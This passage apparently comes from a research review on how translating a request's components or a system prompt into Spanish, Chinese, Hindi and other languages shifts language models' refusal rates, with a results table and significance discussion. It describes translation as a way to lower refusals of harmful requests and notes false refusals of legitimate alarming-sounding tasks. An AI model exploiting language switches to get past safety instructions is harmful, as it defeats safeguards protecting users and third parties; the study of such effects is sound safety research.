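Grammar could still have a smaller effect. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They split each of 190 harmful English requests into a requesting phrase, such as "Write a script", and the harmful content. They translated one part into Chinese or Spanish and left the other in English. They then compared the refusal rate when only the requesting phrase was translated with the rate when only the harmful content was.

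The table gives the difference in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive number means the model refused more often when the requesting phrase was the translated part.

| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | +5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | +1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
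| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

The differences of about five points come from few requests. With Gemini in Spanish, for example, the outcome changed for only 14 of the 188 requests with usable answers, 12 in one direction and two in the other. Running several tests makes a chance finding more likely, so Zhou and colleagues applied a correction that requires stronger evidence. After the correction, all three p-values were 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With a second judge, the two Spanish results fell below the threshold, so they are best described as borderline.

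Mistral's Spanish result is much stronger, with 28 changes in one direction and two in the other, and it remains significant after the correction. However, the researchers added Mistral and GPT-5.4 mini after seeing the first results, so they call this part of the study exploratory. Confirming the result would require a new experiment with different requests.

Some of the results are evidence against a large effect of grammar. The command is in the requesting phrase, so if Spanish or Chinese imperatives had a different force, translating that phrase should change the refusal rate. For Gemini and DeepSeek, translating it lowered the rate by only one or two points on average, which could easily be chance. The language of the harmful content had a larger effect in three of the four combinations of model and language.

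The study doesn't isolate the effect of obligation or politeness, though. The harmful content is usually longer than the requesting phrase (an average of 14.3 characters against 6.1 in the Chinese translations), so translating it puts more of the prompt into the other language. It also contains the words that reveal the harm, which a model may detect less readily in Spanish than in English. The amount of translated text or the vocabulary could therefore account for all the differences in the table.

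More importantly, the researchers replaced English commands with Spanish or Chinese commands but never compared a command with a polite question or a statement of obligation. The translation software also determined whether the Spanish commands were familiar or formal. The English words around the translated part make the prompts unlike anything most Spanish speakers would type.

For DeepSeek, the difference was 5.8 points larger in Spanish than in Chinese, and this contrast did remain significant after the correction. It shows an interaction between the language and the part of the sentence that the researchers translated, not between the language and obligation strength or politeness.

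Researchers could test how politeness affects refusals by using harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. They could phrase the question as a casual command, a formal command and an indirect request in both Spanish and English. If the formal command reduced false refusals more in Spanish than in English, and the models understood all the versions equally well, grammar would be a reasonable explanation. This result might not apply to harmful requests, but it would show that the form of a request can affect whether a model refuses it.

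### Translating the safety instructions

The grammar of the system prompt may matter too, since the prompt often contains the instruction to be careful. In a further experiment, Nawal and colleagues translated the system prompt and the descriptions of the tool and kept everything else the same. This raised the commercial models' use of the tool on harmful requests by 5.8 to 12.1 points in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili, and all four increases were statistically significant.

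The English system prompt tells the model to "evaluate the request" before using the tool. The model might refuse less often in Hindi because the translation weakens this obligation, making it sound like advice. But it may also follow any safety instruction less reliably in Hindi, or the translated description may make the tool more inviting. Separating these possibilities would require translations that differ only in how strongly they express the duty to check.

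The increase resembles Wuhrmann and colleagues' result with Swiss court documents, in which Llama refused fewer legitimate tasks when the system prompt was in the same language as the request. Matching the languages increased compliance in both studies. Higher compliance is dangerous when the request is harmful, even though it helps with legitimate tasks such as summarising a court judgment.

A business that checks the safety of a translated system prompt should test it on both harmful requests and legitimate ones that sound alarming, because a change that reduces one kind of error may increase the other.
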